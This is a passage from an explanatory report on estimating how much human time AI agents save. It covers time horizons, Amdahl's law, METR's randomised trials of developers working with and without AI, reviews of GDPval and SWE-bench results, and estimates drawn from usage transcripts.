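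Longer horizons also change which tasks people hand over. Suppose the horizon doubles and people give the agent 16-hour tasks, at which it again succeeds half the time. If supervision time also doubles, the factor stays at 1.5, but the saving per task doubles from 2.7 hours to 5.3. More of the person's work may also become worth handing over, which can matter more than the gain on any single task.

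### The rest of the working day

A factor of 1.5 applies only to the tasks the person gives to the agent. If these tasks make up a fraction f of the unaided workload and have a time savings factor of s, the factor for the whole workload is

1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

If half of a 40-hour week consists of such tasks, those 20 hours shrink to 13.3 and the other 20 stay the same. The week's work then takes 33.3 hours, and the overall factor is 1.2. If the delegated tasks took no human time, the factor would be 2.

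This limit is called Amdahl's law. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses it in the form 1 ÷ (1 − f), where f is the share of work automated. This form applies when the automated tasks take almost no time, in which case a tenfold gain would require automating 90% of the work.

The limit assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they tend to do more of whatever AI has sped up. In a May note, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing code changes. AI doubles the engineer's speed on code but not on documents. The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. If the engineer keeps the same hours and writes twice as many code changes, the new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies between the two,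 because the engineer chose to make the extra changes only once they took less time.

Kwa (2026) studies the same question with a standard economic formula for output that needs two inputs. One number in it, the elasticity of substitution, sets how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of the other. Applied to a person who used to spend half of their time on tasks that can now go to an agent, it gives these gains in output:

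| Factor on delegated tasks | Same mix of work (elasticity 0) | Same split of hours (elasticity 1) | Work shifts easily (elasticity 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 24 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 12.5 |

The assumption hardly matters for the realistic factor of 1.5 but matters a lot for large factors. Counting only instructing time therefore also makes the overall gain depend heavily on a quantity that nobody has measured well.

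Kwa used the formula to interpret a figure from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and the rest is a strict bottleneck, code output can at most double. An eightfold rise therefore rules out a strict bottleneck, provided the new code is worth as much as the old. Kwa estimates that researchers' output rose by a factor of 2.75 to 2.91 for elasticities from 0.5 to 2.

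The condition about the value of the code may not hold. AI may use more lines for the same function, and people may write programs they would never have bothered with otherwise. Adjusting for plausible extra length, and for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, lowers the estimate to about 2. Kwa's central guess is 2.5, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with the modelling.

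### Several agents at once

Running several agents at once shortens elapsed time, but it does not by itself reduce the human time each task needs. If the eight-hour task needs 320 minutes of human time, a person with 480 minutes a day can complete an average of 1.5 such tasks a day whether they run two agents or twenty, because their attention is the limit.

Concurrency does get rid of waiting. A person who watches each two-hour run spends 440 minutes per task and completes about 1.1 a day. Working on another task during the run brings this back to 1.5. If A is agent run time, one person is fully busy with 1 + A/H tasks in progress, which is about 1.4 here. If the agent never failed, each task would take 80 minutes of attention, and the person would be fully busy with 2.5 tasks in progress and complete six a day. Longer runs would leave room for more agents, but the person would still complete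 only six tasks a day.

Switching between tasks also takes time. If the person needed an extra 20 minutes per task to remember what each agent was doing, the factor would fall from 1.5 to 1.4. Agents that check one another's work could raise the limit by cutting checking time, provided the person trusts the result. Usage records would show how many agents people actually run at once.

### Errors in both directions

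When failed attempts leave nothing usable, the hours saved per task are p · T − S. The agent completes half of the eight-hour tasks, so it replaces an average of four hours of unaided work per task. Subtracting 80 minutes of supervision leaves about 2.7 hours saved. Kwa's METR note describes a horizon as the amount of human labour an AI can replace at a 50% success rate. That is a fair description, but the amount does not account for failures or supervision. Treating an eight-hour horizon as eight hours saved overstates the saving threefold.

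The opposite mistake is to label the system by the time a person spends supervising it. Each task needs 80 minutes of supervision, but calling the agent an "80-minute system" would understate what it does, because a successful run produces eight hours' worth of work. The label would also fall to 40 minutes if a new model needed only half as much supervision for the same task, even though that model would be more useful.

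The mismatch also appears in real software work. Epoch AI studied the code that people contributed to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked three AI models to estimate how long each accepted change would take an experienced engineer without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's output would have taken more than 24 hours to produce unaided, which a record of that person's working hours could not show. The estimates don't measure whether the work was worth doing.

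### A horizon in dollars

The formulas so far leave out the cost of the AI, which makes little difference on typical benchmark tasks. Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of the cost of a person. At $150 an hour, the eight-hour task costs $1,200 unaided. With AI, the person's 5.3 hours cost $800 and the AI adds about $36.

In AI research the balance can be very different, because experiments use expensive computing time. In July 2026 METR (2026) proposed measuring agents on such work by their expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to make quick progress and then stall, while people improve more steadily, so the agent achieves more for the money only on budgets below the horizon.

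METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two leading contributors, used an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record, and concluded that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, 16 hours of work costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

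METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to spend over five days on improving one of the recent records. Spending included model fees and graphics processors, and experiments made up 70–90% of most totals. METR reran the agents' solutions many times to separate real gains from noise. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved nothing, so their expenditure horizons were $0. GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1%, for a horizon of $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 improved it by about 1.5%, for a horizon of $3,300. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's.

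These horizons depend heavily on what a person's improvement costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR concluded that agents working alone had so far done little for progress on NanoGPT, on which people had spent an estimated $250,000 worth of labour. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test the newest models. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, 18 models worked alone in 153 runs on a related contest to reduce the number of training steps. The best, Fable 5, closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run. Its scores are not linked to costs, so they do not give an expenditure horizon for Fable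 5, but a horizon for Opus 4.8 is clearly out of date as a measure of the best models.

An expenditure horizon, like a time horizon, does not measure savings. At Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon of $3,300, the agent and a person achieve the same result for the same money, so using the agent saves nothing. The saving is greatest at some smaller budget, where the difference between what the agent and a person would cost for the same improvement is largest. METR calls this difference the cost saving and considers it a better guide to economic value, though harder to estimate.

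The measure could include supervision, but METR's NanoGPT figures do not. The agents worked alone, and their costs exclude the time of the people who set up the runs, retested the solutions or reviewed them for the contest. According to METR's review of metrics, spending should ideally include all costs. Adding a fixed supervision cost would shift an agent's curve to the right, but METR says this would not change these horizons dramatically, because the agents had mostly stopped improving by then. The cost saving, however, would fall by the full cost of supervision, so four hours at $150 an hour would reduce it by $600.

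METR also sketched a curve for a person working with an agent, which should lie above the other two if people use AI sensibly. The sketch is not based on data. Measuring the real curve would take an experiment comparing people working with and without AI.

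## Experiments that time people working with AI

The examples in the previous section used invented supervision and repair times. To measure real ones, researchers time people working with AI and compare them with people doing similar work without it. The best-known experiment tested tools from early 2025, so its result applies to those tools and not to today's agents.

### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

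In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 programmers complete 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. The programmers contributed regularly to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

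Each programmer listed bugs to fix, features to add and other work that their project needed, and tried to split anything longer than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that task. Because they wrote down the tasks and forecasts before the toss, they could not pick easier work for one group.

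The programmers could use any AI tools on 136 tasks, or none if they thought AI wouldn't help. They could not use generative AI on the other 110. When AI was allowed, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour instead of a bonus for each finished task, because a bonus might have encouraged them to rush or to split tasks further.

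The programmers reported their own active time, both before submitting the code for review and while making any changes the reviewer requested. Time spent waiting for the reviewer did not count. The total is the human time with AI, including the work needed to meet the project's standards, which a benchmark's automatic tests leave out.

Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), a time savings factor of 0.84. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the programmers' forecasts suggested that the AI group happened to have slightly harder tasks, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this. Twelve of the 16 programmers were slower with AI.

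Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI and used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, and the AI was unreliable. The AI also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, and one programmer compared it to a new contributor. The slowdown was larger on tasks that the programmers knew well, though the sample was too small to say much about any single cause.

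Lack of practice with the tools could also have mattered. Programmers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with Cursor, but the only one who had used it for longer was faster with AI. After publication, a second programmer told METR they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. Including that person's tasks reduced the apparent gain among experienced users from about 25% to roughly zero.

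Earlier trials had found large gains on simpler work. In a 2023 trial by Peng and colleagues, freelance programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot wrote a basic web server 56% faster. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, lists published trials by their effects on both time and quality. In one, a writing experiment by Noy and Zhang, people took 40% less time with AI and got grades 18% higher.

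Like METR's time-horizon tasks, these tasks were self-contained and new to the people doing them. A time horizon is therefore better evidence about tasks like building the web server than about a maintainer's work on a familiar project.

### Where the time went

To see how the programmers spent their time, Becker and colleagues had people label 143 hours of screen recordings at intervals of about ten seconds. They dropped recordings that had long gaps or whose length differed from the reported time by more than 20%, which left 74 recordings covering 84 hours.

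With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share instructing the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time and waiting took about 4%. On a task that takes two hours with AI, that is about 11 minutes of review and cleanup and 5 minutes of waiting.

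The 9% seems small, given that three quarters of the programmers reported reading every line the AI wrote and 56% often made major changes to it. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Some of their time went to work they later threw away. One programmer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then deleted everything and did it by hand. In the expected-time formula, this is a failure that leaves nothing usable.

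The recordings also miss some of the repair work. METR started with the shorter ones, and many programmers didn't record the small changes they made after review. Those changes took an average of 15 minutes on tasks with AI and 9 minutes on tasks without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Recording lengths provide a check on the reported times. On recorded tasks, the slowdown was 25% by recording length and 24% by the programmers' own reports. The rule about waiting made little difference because an early-2025 assistant usually answered within seconds or a few minutes. The rule matters far more for an agent that runs for two hours.

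### The gap between belief and measurement

Before starting, the programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting an average cut of 39% and 54 machine-learning experts predicting 38%. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review of such trials, calculates that tasks took about 56% longer than the programmers expected, since 1.19 divided by 0.76 is about 1.56.

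The programmers were good at judging which tasks were long. Their forecasts for tasks with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times. They also had some sense of where AI would help, since they were not slowed down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings. But overall, they underestimated how long tasks would take with AI.

This error is hard to notice from experience because a programmer does each task only once and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way. AI can also make work feel easier without making it faster. Some programmers said using it took less effort, though others disagreed. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, and they may have valued something about it other than speed.

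### The follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools such as the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reported the results in February. Ten of the original programmers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, some of them small and recent. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR again chose at random whether AI was allowed on each task, but this time it paid the programmers $50 an hour.

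| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Follow-up, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Follow-up, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both intervals in the follow-up include zero, so the data are compatible with a large saving, no saving or a small loss. The change from +19% to −18% does not measure how much the tools improved for the original group, because six of its 16 members did not take part again.

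METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speed-up. Many programmers refused to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and the lower pay probably made this worse. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them by hand. One told METR that they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours.

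Leaving out a single task can substantially change the estimated time saving. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. If the programmer submits only the nine, AI appears to cut time by 10%. With all ten, the average cut is 28%, based on the geometric mean of the ratios of time with AI to time by hand. METR's early-2025 analysis used an average of this kind, which counts every task equally whatever its length. Total hours fall by 52%, from 38 to 18.2.

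The programmers could also abandon tasks after the coin toss. Some were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people drop the hardest of these tasks, working without AI looks faster than it is. Some programmers also said that they produced different amounts of documentation or testing with AI, so the work done with and without it may not be equivalent.

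*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), reanalysed that experiment's data. AI sped up the whole sample by 6%, the tasks with the largest forecast time savings by 12%, and the programmer who gained most by 25%. The data omit tasks that people never submitted, and no reanalysis can recover them.

METR thinks programmers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but bases this mainly on conversations with participants. It calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

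### New designs and later trials

METR proposed shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, which might persuade more people to follow the rules. It also proposed assigning each person to work with AI or without it for the whole study, which would stop people from holding back particular tasks. But this would give people who dislike working without AI a stronger reason to stay away, and it would make the results noisier because people differ in speed.

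Differences in speed between programmers could add considerable noise. Suppose that 57 programmers differ so much that one standard deviation is a factor of two in speed, and that about half of them get AI. Even if AI had no effect, the estimated change in time would fall between −30% and +43% in 95% of such trials, so a real saving of 20% would be hard to detect. Comparing each person with their own earlier work would reduce this noise.

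Another option is to give everyone the same task, as METR has since done in its study of a fixed research task. The study compared two models, so nobody had to work without AI. Speed-ups on the same task multiply, so if Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast as working alone, the measured 1.8-fold speed-up from moving to Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast. Measuring the speed-up from Opus 4.6 would still require people willing to work without AI.

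METR also proposed analysing records such as agent transcripts, combining surveys with time-use studies, and continuing to build benchmarks. These methods avoid having to recruit people to work without AI, but they lack a randomised comparison. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes* listed no newer trial of programmers with and without AI, and in December METR's home page still featured the early-2025 trial.

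*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports a small comparison in which a company's robotics developers did timed tasks over two days, with or without an agent. Developers with the agent finished only 3 of 12 attempts within the time limit, and took at least as long as those without it on every task. On one task with a 60-minute limit, both developers with the agent ran out of time, while the two without it finished in 38 and 42 minutes.

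A time limit hides the size of such a gap, because nobody knows how much longer the unfinished attempts would have taken. The quality results were also mixed. On a documentation task that nobody finished in time, both attempts with the agent partly met the requirements and neither attempt without it did. Because the experiment involved few people and specialised work, it mainly shows that tools newer than those of early 2025 can still slow people down.

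### Timing the checking of office work

In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office tasks, GPT-5's 90-fold speed advantage shrank to a factor of 1.12 once an expert reviewed each result and redid the ones that weren't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that if the expert instead keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, GPT-5's factor rises to 1.39. GPT-4o's falls from 0.87 to 0.46, because the expert would have to review about eight results to find a good one. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which makes retrying look better than it is, and that the expert never improves the instructions or gets quicker at reviewing, which makes it look worse.

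The experts reported their own working times, which averaged 404 minutes, but the 109 minutes of review came from software that logged how long graders took the first time they judged a task. The graders ranked unlabelled results and explained their choices. Someone who had set the task might check the results faster, or more slowly if they were responsible for any mistakes.

The published factors also use one average success rate for all tasks, although AI won less often in GDPval on long tasks, where redoing the work takes longest. If half the tasks took one hour and half took about 12.5 hours, the average would still be 404 minutes. If GPT-5 then won 49% of the short tasks and 29% of the long ones, its average win rate would still be 39%, but its factor would drop from 1.12 to about 1.02.

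GDPval's factors leave out the effort of writing instructions, which also affect the success rate. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. A person who spends less time on instructions may get more failures.

The most important assumption is that every losing result has to be redone from scratch. *Counting the Bandages* treats the time needed for fixing as unknown and concludes that GPT-5's factor is between 1.12 and 3.56. The upper limit applies if nothing needs fixing after review. GDPval's ratings help narrow the range. Other experts rated about 29% of the losing results bad or catastrophic. If a person redid only those and used the rest as they were, the factor would be about 2.2. That person would be accepting some work that was worse than an expert's, and would have to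 spot every bad result during review.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI produces per unit of energy, uses recorded times for GDPval tasks that experts completed alone and with AI. The time with AI includes setting up the task, monitoring, reviewing, correcting and waiting, and on some tasks it was longer than the time without AI. Different people completed each task with and without AI, so a difference in time on any one task may reflect the people as much as the AI.

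Other researchers still report only the naive comparison of AI time with human time, though some warn about it. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of AI on auditing documents, agents typically took 7 to 12 minutes on work that would take auditors an estimated 2 to 12 hours. The agents were therefore about 10 to 100 times faster, but the estimates leave out senior review and corrections, so this ratio does not measure the time saved.

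The same benchmark tested whether agents could do some of the checking. Ten models each reviewed 45 completed documents and corrected any errors they found. The average score rose for every model, but some documents got worse. An agent's review could therefore leave fewer errors for a person to find, but the person would still have to check the documents.

### Repairing code that passes its tests

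In software, an agent's code can pass every automated test and still need hours of work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) measured how much work remained after an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the open-source projects in METR's early-2025 trial. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers between 20 minutes and four hours, averaging 1.3 hours.

The agent's code passed the original programmers' tests on 38% of attempts. METR's researchers read 15 of its solutions in full and found none that the projects could have accepted without changes. The four that passed the programmers' tests did not include adequate new tests, and three had poor documentation. One of the four had a fault in its main function that the programmers' tests had not caught.

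METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix a solution, or 26 minutes if the solution had passed the tests. These averages imply about 48 minutes for the 11 solutions that failed the tests, well below the 78 minutes that the tasks took on average. Failed attempts were therefore still useful, and the expected-time formula would overstate the time needed if it assumed that every failure meant starting again.

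With an average repair of 42 minutes, a programmer would have had 36 minutes to instruct the agent and check its work before the time saving disappeared. That suggests the agent could save some time, which is hard to reconcile with a 19% slowdown on work from the same projects. The likely reason is that METR's researchers estimated the repair times without anyone carrying out the repairs. They had the human solution in front of them, and a programmer who has to find the faults first would probably take longer. METR describes the estimates as very rough.

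In March METR (2026) repeated the grading on a larger scale, using SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bug fixes. Four programmers who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions and 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human solutions. After adjusting for this strictness, METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests.

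The time horizon depended heavily on the standard for success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes if success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes if the maintainer had to accept the code. Both figures are uncertain because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length, but the gap is large and appeared for every model. Newer models may do better.

Code that a maintainer rejects can take much less work to fix than code that fails a test. Many of the rejections were about code quality, such as excessive length or not following the project's style, which one more instruction to the agent might fix. The agents had a single attempt with no feedback, while human contributors usually get to respond to comments. An 8-minute horizon therefore doesn't mean that people would have to redo all longer work.

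METR asked the maintainers to record how long each review took and to estimate how long they would need to write the solution themselves. It published results on acceptance but not on time. METR suggests a future study that compares how long agents and people take to produce a finished solution, including rounds of review and correction. Such a study would measure the repair time that GDPval and the first grading study had to assume or estimate.

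### When one person runs several agents

All of these experiments record a time for each task. That works when a person does one task at a time, but many programmers now start several agents and move between them. In the follow-up trial, some participants told METR that they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken because they had worked on something else while the agent ran. METR (2026) made the same point in its progress report for February.

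Suppose a programmer starts agents on three tasks at nine o'clock, switches between them all morning and finishes all three at noon. Each would have taken two hours by hand. The programmer has done six hours of work in three, but the result for each task depends on how they record the time:

| Recorded time | Per task | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time from start to finish | 3 hours | +50% |
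| The programmer's attention, divided equally | 1 hour | −50% |
| Only the minutes spent typing instructions | 10 minutes | −92% |

METR's rule of counting active time corresponds to the second row, which gives the right answer here. But the programmer has to remember how three hours of attention were divided between three tasks. Mistakes in dividing the time cancel out in the total if all three tasks are in the AI group, but not if the programmer works by hand on a no-AI task while agents handle the others. If the programmer spends half an hour answering the agents' questions and records it under the no-AI task, that task seems to take two and a half hours instead of two, and the AI tasks seem to take half an hour less than they did.

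Interruptions can also slow down the work done without AI. Randomly assigning each task to be done with or without AI assumes that using AI on one task doesn't affect the others, which is no longer true when tasks overlap in time. One remedy is to time people instead of tasks. METR (2026) does this in a February analysis of agent transcripts, which counts each ten-minute period once, however many agents the person is using.

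A controlled trial could do the same by giving each person a fixed list of tasks and measuring the total hours they need, with AI in some weeks and without it in others. Agents would have to stop at the end of each AI week so that their work did not carry over into the next. The total would include switching, waiting time the person could not use and time lost to failed attempts, and nobody would have to divide it between tasks. The people who rely most on agents would still be the least willing to take part, so the trial would probably miss the largest gains.

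A fixed list would also leave out work that exists only because of the agents. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' use of coding agents, collected 44 descriptions of work that people had done in the past month only because they had an agent. Only one described work that would have happened anyway, but more slowly. The rest have no realistic unaided time for comparison, because without an agent the engineer would probably have spent those hours on something else.

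## Estimates of time saved from usage transcripts

Some people won't join a trial because they refuse to work without AI, but their coding agents still store a transcript of every session, with their messages, the agent's actions and the code it changed. In February 2026, METR published a study in which its researcher Amy Deng tried to estimate time savings from such transcripts alone. She used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January, excluding any with confidential information. For each person and day, she calculated a time savings factor from two estimated times.

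### Two estimates from one file

Deng used AI models to estimate the unaided human time. GPT-4o shortened each transcript by summarising the agent's actions while keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who already knew the context would need to produce the same result by hand.

Deng instructed GPT-5 to credit only work that succeeded. If the user rejected the output, or dropped a request halfway and asked for something else, that part counted as zero minutes. So did setting up the agent, explaining code from the same session, and fixing trivial bugs that an engineer would not have made. The user's time on all of this still counted as time with AI. A failure therefore lowers the factor, but only through the time lost in the session. If the user gave up on the agent and did the job by hand, those hours appear in neither estimate.

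Deng measured the time a person spent with AI by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting each one in which they typed at least one message. A window counted only once, even if they typed in several sessions during it.

A typed message shows only that the person was there at that moment. The rule undercounts when someone reads code, runs the program or thinks for more than ten minutes without typing. It also misses work outside the session, such as repairs in an editor or changes a colleague requests later. It can also overcount, because a five-second approval counts as ten minutes even if the person spent the rest of that time on something else.

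The gap can be large for the programmer from the first section, who spent four hours on the eight-hour trading task with an agent. If the programmer took an hour to write the instructions in a text file and pasted them in as one message, that hour counts as ten minutes. If the two hours of checking included messages in six different ten-minute windows, they count as one hour. The hour of writing code by hand doesn't count at all, so the total is 70 minutes instead of 240. The judge's estimate covers only the agent's share of the program, perhaps seven of the eight hours, so the estimated factor is 420 ÷ 70 = 6, while the true factor is 2.

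Long gaps between a user's messages are likely because agents write a lot. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, each user message produced an average of 2,400 words of output. Reading that at 240 words a minute takes ten minutes, a whole window. Users who skim take less time but risk missing mistakes.

### What METR found

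The seven people's factors ranged from 2.1 to 11.6. Resampling each person's days to allow for chance variation widened the range to about 1.5 to 13.

| Staff member | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Main agents running at once | Time savings factor | Implied unaided hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.3 | 2.32 | 11.6 | 132 |
| B | 4.1 | 1.52 | 6.3 | 26 |
| C | 3.9 | 1.40 | 5.1 | 20 |
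| D | 2.0 | 1.17 | 3.9 | 8 |
| E | 3.0 | 1.19 | 3.3 | 10 |
| F | 3.2 | 1.26 | 3.2 | 10 |
| G | 1.3 | 1.05 | 2.1 | 3 |

The last column multiplies the hours by the factor, so it is only a rough guide, but it makes the top result easier to judge. By this estimate, staff member A produced the equivalent of some 3,400 hours of unaided work over 26 active days in January, or about 20 months of full-time labour. An engineer might well need that long to reproduce it all by hand, but METR probably would not have paid for 20 months of work to get it.

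To check the judge, Deng collected 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated the unaided time for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated eight more from the resulting code changes and issue reports. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, with some larger misses, and the two sets correlated at 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. Deng considers this good enough to tell a factor of 1 from 10 or 100, but treats individual factors as approximate.

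The people's figures were also estimates, and nobody had timed the work. Anthropic had earlier found a correlation of 0.67 between software developers' estimates and the tracked times for their tasks. If people estimate their own work that unreliably, close agreement with them is weak evidence that the judge's estimates are accurate. In a second check, on one staff member, lines of committed code explained about 46% of the daily variation in the judge's estimates.

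The judge gave a longer time than the person on most of the 34 samples. It tended to assume that a task had succeeded when the user left without complaining. It also read each transcript separately, so it could credit work that the user undid or retried in a later session. For a few days Deng asked several staff members how many times faster Claude Code had made their work, and every answer was below the estimate from the transcripts. Such impressions can themselves be too high, as in METR's early-2025 trial, where programmers believed in a speed-up that didn't exist.

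### Several agents at once

Staff member A, who had the highest factor, also ran the most agents. A averaged 2.74 agents active at once, including subagents that a main agent starts to handle parts of a task, while the other six averaged between 1.07 and 1.57. A often had more than ten terminal sessions open and wrote detailed plans and checking instructions in advance, so that agents could sometimes run for one to three hours or more. Some of A's agents ran in a loop that kept giving them the same instructions, and Deng notes that this may inflate the count without adding real work.

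Concurrency doesn't explain the whole difference between people, since dividing each person's factor by their number of main agents still leaves 5.0 for A and 2.0 for G. Deng cautions that the link between concurrency and time saved may not be causal, and that the extra tasks people start in parallel may be worth less. But if concurrency does save time, a trial in which people do one task at a time would understate what AI can do for them.

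One of A's sessions had a factor of 196. A sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools, a job the judge estimated at 785 minutes. For this analysis of single sessions, Deng split each window equally among the sessions in which A had typed, and so counted only four minutes of A's time for the evaluation. Reading the results properly would have taken longer. Such extremes don't seem to drive A's overall figure, since the mean and median across sessions were fairly close.

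Anthropic's records of its own staff show much higher concurrency. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the same study found that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the six hours include that waiting, agents actually worked only about 1.2 hours per employee hour, close to the figure for most of METR's staff.

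Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor agents, and such work grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today. METR's judge would assign zero unaided minutes to much of this work, but the ten-minute windows would still count the time people spent on it, so the time savings factor would fall.

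### Why the factor is an upper bound

Deng calls the factor a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive a person has become, both on the tasks they do with Claude Code and across all their work. This is partly because the judge's estimates are long. Staff also specialise, so they would often finish their usual tasks faster than the generic experienced engineer whose time the judge estimates. Two other problems would remain even if all the times were exact.

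The first is task substitution. With an agent, people do things they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a convenient tool. Of the eight code changes that one staff member assessed for Deng, 3.5 would not have happened without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated unaided time. Counting that work as worthless would reduce a time savings factor of 4 to 2.1, which is too low because the person thought the work was worth at least the few minutes it took with AI. In an internal Anthropic survey that Deng cites, employees said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise.

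In its May note on task substitution, METR calls the extreme cases "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them cheap. The earlier example of the engineer whose day is half documents and half code changes comes from this note, which also has a more extreme version. A document takes one hour with or without AI, but a code change drops from five hours to one, and the engineer keeps dividing the eight-hour day equally:

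- Before AI, the day produces four documents and 0.8 of a code change. With AI, the same output takes 4.8 hours, a gain of 67%.
- With AI, the day produces four documents and four code changes. Without AI, that output would have taken 24 hours, a gain of 200%.
- If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times code changes, it rises by 124%.

Transcripts contain only the work people chose to do once they had AI, so a study based on them measures something like the 200%. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the model behind this ranking, in which a person divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value. The ranking can fail if people misjudge where AI helps them, as the programmers in METR's trial did.

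The second problem is task selection. People use an agent where they expect it to help, and the transcripts omit the rest of the day. Deng's example is a researcher who spends four hours coding with Claude Code at a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings that AI doesn't shorten. The day's work would take 16 + 4 = 20 hours unaided, so the overall factor is 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5.

The factor of 2.5 is based on how the researcher's day is divided with AI. If coding had filled half of the day before AI, the formula for a whole workload would give a factor of only 1.6 for doing the same work. The coding factor is not a strict upper bound on the overall factor, because AI can also help outside the coding agent. If the researcher spent two of the four meeting hours working with a chatbot at a factor of 10 instead, the day would contain 38 hours of unaided work, and the overall factor would be 4.75, higher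 than for coding alone. Deng thinks this is unlikely for the staff in the study.

### Anthropic's estimates from chat conversations

Deng's definition of the factor follows Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), which studied a different kind of transcript. It used Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat service, would take with and without AI. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and AI cut that by about 80%, a factor of 5. The saving was only 20% for checking diagnostic images but about 95% for compiling information from reports.

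With this method, even the time spent with AI is a model's estimate from the transcript. Anthropic prompts Claude to estimate the user's minutes from the number and complexity of their messages, realistic typing and reading speeds, and the time needed to think and to review the output. The prompt also covers time spent applying suggestions or running code outside the conversation, if that is directly relevant. The figure is therefore meant to include some checking. But the transcript doesn't show what happens after the last message, and Anthropic says it cannot account for the time people spend outside the chat, including on validating Claude's work.

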